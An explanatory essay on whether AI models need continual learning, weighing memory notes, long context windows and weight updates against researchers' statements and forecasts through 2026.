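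The fact that some things change faster than others is a more promising regularity, and the brain seems to use it. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns with little overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. Hassabis, who studied the hippocampus for his doctorate, told the Y Combinator audience that the brain replays important episodes during sleep, which fits new knowledge into old. DeepMind borrowed this idea for its 2013 Atari program, which replayed its successful attempts many times.

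Hope and Google's sleep phase give the network memory that updates at several speeds, but an agent can also get this from ordinary files. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 forum post, makes the comparison with people, who hold about ten items in working memory, keep recent events in the hippocampus for hours to weeks, and slowly move what lasts into long-term memory. A model with a million-token window and searchable documents has far more room in its fast memory, so it may be able to leave the slow step to the next model's training.

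In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever gave a reason to doubt that people's advantage in learning comes from detailed built-in knowledge. He granted that evolution may have given people a strong prior for vision, hearing and movement, and said that at five he could probably recognise cars well enough to drive, even though a small child has seen little variety. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which he argued are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for. He concluded that people have a better way of learning, and declined to say what he thinks it is.

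A better way of learning is itself an inductive bias, built into the learning rule. So the argument counts against elaborate stores of facts or graphs, but it supports the idea that something general is missing, much as convolution was general across all kinds of pictures. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, from February 2026, Amodei gave Patel a different explanation. He said that a language model starts from random weights, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions wired to its inputs and outputs. Pretraining therefore has to do some of what evolution does for people, as well as what a person learns in a lifetime. On this view, its need for trillions of tokens doesn't show that a trained model learns badly. No decisive experiment supports either explanation.

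### Are long histories scarce?

Text is abundant, but there are few records of an agent doing a job for months with a judgement of the result. Lambert expects scale to be enough, yet he concedes in Interconnects that agents have nothing like the internet's supply of text from which to learn complex tasks. Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, makes the same point about computer use, and adds that examples take longer to produce as tasks get longer. Nobody can check the result of a two-hour task until the agent has finished it.

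Sutskever explained to Patel why this slows training. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it learns nothing until then. A value function, which estimates along the way whether things are going well, would let the model learn sooner. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows before the game ends that something went wrong.

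The main shortage is of scores. Yang and colleagues used 4,000 tasks for GrepMem. If a developer wanted that many training histories, each 15 million tokens long, the histories would total 60 billion tokens. That is a small fraction of what pretraining uses, although a model would have to generate the text. But the collection would contain only 4,000 final scores.

Training may not need histories of that length, or from every kind of job. Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning is following the same path as pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of fiction and generalised badly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the web and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as roughly estimating the next price in a list of house sizes and prices. He expects a similar change as the range of practice tasks widens.

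Patel made the opposing case in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He said AI companies were paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might use, and he argued that this practice is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. If they won't learn this way, he argued, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the mental work people can, is not close.

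The dilemma leaves out the possibility that practice with many programs teaches a model how to learn a new one. The small models that Yang's and Luo's groups trained got better at using their memory on new tasks, though most of these tasks were of kinds the models had practised. It is still an open question between Patel and Amodei whether the skill carries over to an unfamiliar job.

Data from a single workplace will always be scarce, whatever a company spends on training. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that a month's record of one job is a tiny amount of text for fine-tuning. To learn a job in its weights, a model would therefore need a strong prior, as vision models did when they were trained on a few thousand pictures. A model that keeps notes on the job instead needs only the skill of writing and using them, which companies can train on tasks from many workplaces.

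### Starting from a pretrained model

Unlike the early vision networks, an agent starts with a model already trained on text that covers diaries, filing systems and version histories. Luo's experiments suggest that this training gives the agent a prior in favour of plain files over special memory tools.

Amodei's case rests on learning within the context window. He told Patel that after pretraining, models learn and adapt well within a context of a million tokens, which he compared to days of human learning. Reading a million words at 250 words a minute takes about 67 hours, so the comparison is fair in terms of reading time.

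Patel objects that much of what people learn on a job can't be written down in notes. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next, who must then play Charlie Parker from the notes alone. After spending more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast, he found models mediocre at choosing clips and tidying transcripts, and unable to improve through feedback. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs, but the next session started from scratch. Even in programming, Claude Code sometimes undid an optimisation they had worked out together, because compaction had dropped the reason for it.

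Lambert replies in Interconnects that this is "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He doesn't know of anyone who has put all the relevant context of their job into a form a model can read. His newsletter's archive is about 500,000 tokens, which would fit in a context window, but he says he has never tried putting it in one. Amodei told Patel that an AI video editor would go through past interviews and the history of edits, read how audiences responded, and question the staff.

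The replies answer some of Patel's complaints better than others. A raw log would have kept the reason for the optimisation and the four paragraphs of corrections, so the next session could have started with them in view. The replies work less well for the saxophone example, because a complete recording of someone else's practice doesn't train a player's fingers. It is hard to say in general how closely office work resembles playing the saxophone.

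Patel suggested that AI advanced quickly in programming because a codebase is an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei answered that this proves his point, since a model that reads the codebase gets from its context what takes a new employee six months to learn. Both could be right, in which case AI's progress in any other job would depend on how much of that job somebody has written down.

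Pretraining doesn't solve everything. The models that kept acting on outdated information on Continual Learning Bench were pretrained, so pretraining had not taught them when to revise a belief. Pretraining helps designs that learn by updating their weights, but it also creates a risk, because the model starts with a lot of knowledge that new updates could erase.

### Structure in software

Convolution had to be built into the network because a fully connected version of AlexNet would not have fit on its graphics cards, but an agent's memory structure can be implemented in ordinary software around a model whose weights never change.

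*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a simple form of memory for agents. When the agent finishes a task, it writes a few short notes, such as which language a company prefers, that stay in its context window from then on. It also saves longer documentation on disk that it can look up later. Writing such notes is hard because the model has to work out which of its knowledge comes only from its present context and guess how a fresh copy of itself will use what it writes. According to the post, some models, such as Kimi K2.5, also bring up notes when they are irrelevant.

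The post proposes to train this skill directly. After a task, the model writes its notes, and a new copy uses them on another task. The reward is based on how well all the copies do, minus a penalty for long notes. About 89% of the follow-up tasks would be similar to the original, 10% quite different and 1% identical. The different tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. The proposal was an untested sketch when the post appeared, though Luo's training, which rewarded only success at the task, worked on a related principle.

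When a better model comes out, it can use the existing notes and rewrite them more compactly. Privately trained weights don't carry over, so the owner would have to train the new model all over again. But notes give an agent information without making it more intelligent, so gains in intelligence have to wait for the next model. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that an assistant should do something deeper than hold a user's data in its context window, and ideally change the model itself over time, a technique that "has not been cracked yet".

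The most important difference from vision is that no published memory design constrains a system as tightly as convolution does while losing as little. Convolution ruled out nearly every function a layer could compute, but hardly any of the useful ones. The most constraining memory designs, such as lists of extracted facts, discard information that later questions need. A raw log keeps almost everything but imposes almost no structure. A bad memory design is easier to correct than a bad network architecture, though, because a developer can replace memory software without retraining the model.

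Sutton would not be content with fixed weights and better notes. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations need constant updating. They have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Amodei told Patel that he has thought since 2017 that computing, data and a scalable training goal matter far more than clever methods, and that this is essentially the view in Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson*. Given his views on continuous learning, Sutton doesn't accept that the essay's lesson favours today's models with longer contexts. Hope has so far reduced forgetting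 but not cured it.

### Five hundred days in a context window

An online commentator quantified Amodei's view by calculating that a window of 15 million tokens would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day, and judged this more than enough to get from a first day on the job to real competence. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the daily figure. The table applies the same window to other kinds of record, using illustrative figures for tasks and notes from *Prosaic Continual Learning* and a video figure based on Hassabis's remark to Y Combinator that a million tokens hold about 20 minutes of live video.

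| What goes into the window | Tokens per working day | How long 15 million tokens last |
|---|---|---|
| Short notes, 1,000 tokens for each of ten tasks | 10,000 | 1,500 days |
| The commentator's assumption | 30,000 | 500 days |
| The full record of ten tasks of 500,000 tokens | 5,000,000 | 3 days |
| Eight hours of live video | 24,000,000 | 5 hours |

An agent that keeps 30,000 tokens a day while doing such tasks keeps about 0.6% of its record. The estimate therefore assumes that the agent has a good way of choosing what to write in its notes. The commentator had this in mind, imagining megabytes of the model's own observations, and also allowed that the estimate works only for jobs that consist mostly of text.

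The estimate also needs a context window that long. Transformer put the longest windows at one to two million tokens in January 2026. Patel objected that windows had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but much more slowly afterward, and that people notice models getting worse as the text gets longer. Amodei called this an engineering problem. He said that quality drops when a company trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with long ones, and that the main obstacle to longer windows is storing the keys and values for every token. Processing 15 million tokens from the beginning also takes about 225 times as many attention comparisons as processing one million.

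Another participant in the online discussion doubted that models could make good use of more than a few hundred thousand tokens. The commentator replied that memory on a job need not be exact, and only has to be as good as a person's memory of a book read a year ago, when they still have the skills it taught but have forgotten the wording. That standard is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a long window, because good notes might provide loose recall in far fewer tokens.

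An agent can also fail to learn from material that fits in its context window. On Continual Learning Bench, agents with their full history in context missed most of the possible gain even though most histories were short, so a window ten times longer would not by itself fix the problem.

### How the forecasts have fared

Patel's position has changed the most. In June 2025 he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In November 2026 he forecast that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030 (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Earlier that year he would have said this was at least the better part of a decade away. He shortened his forecast because he now expects AI to automate AI research. But eleven days later he repeated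 that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

Patel's own office has changed too. The page for a September 2026 episode, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), includes a sponsor's message about an agent that reads each rough cut, suggests edits based on a file of his preferences, and proposes clips. The message is an advertisement, and people still do the editing, but a preference file is the kind of simple memory he had found inadequate a year earlier.

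Sutskever said in 2025 that a hundredfold increase in scale would not transform everything and that AI had returned to an "age of research". He described the goal as something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who still has to learn each job. Companies have since changed both their methods and their scale, so his claim about scale is hard to test. But AI's rapid progress in 2026 shows that models can advance a long way without learning as people do.

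In January 2026, Hassabis leaned towards thinking that new ideas would be needed, and in April he put the odds at about 50-50. Google's sleep method is a candidate for such an idea, but its published tests cover only small models.

Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might prove easier than it looks. In February 2026 he said that pretraining and learning in context "may just be enough" for most of what he expects from AI, and that there was also a good chance of solving on-the-job learning within one or two years. His suggestion that AI could mostly do without continual learning has held up best. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human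 supervision. This is strong evidence that a model with fixed weights can do long and difficult work, but the history of this work is recorded in code and experiment logs.

Transformer reported Douglas's prediction that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, published results don't support this, unless an agent that keeps useful files counts as "satisfying". In August 2025, Lambert made a more modest forecast of better management of a user's context in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Agents do now keep notes and files between sessions, but they adapt slowly in the sequence tests.

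Some researchers see the remaining weakness elsewhere. In the September debate, Patel asked what technical reason could explain a world without superintelligence in 2036. Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, named poor generalisation together with unsolved continual learning, though he thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to a weakness that better memory alone would not remove. He said each new model catches up with people in some areas, and then its weaker judgement, or its inability to check its own work, becomes the bottleneck.

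Amodei and Patel have both forecast when AI will match a video editor with six months' experience of one podcast. Patel originally forecast 2032, while in February 2026 Amodei gave roughly even odds that it would happen within one to three years. This is a harder test of long contexts and notes than programming has been, because an editor's knowledge of what an audience likes is mostly not written down.
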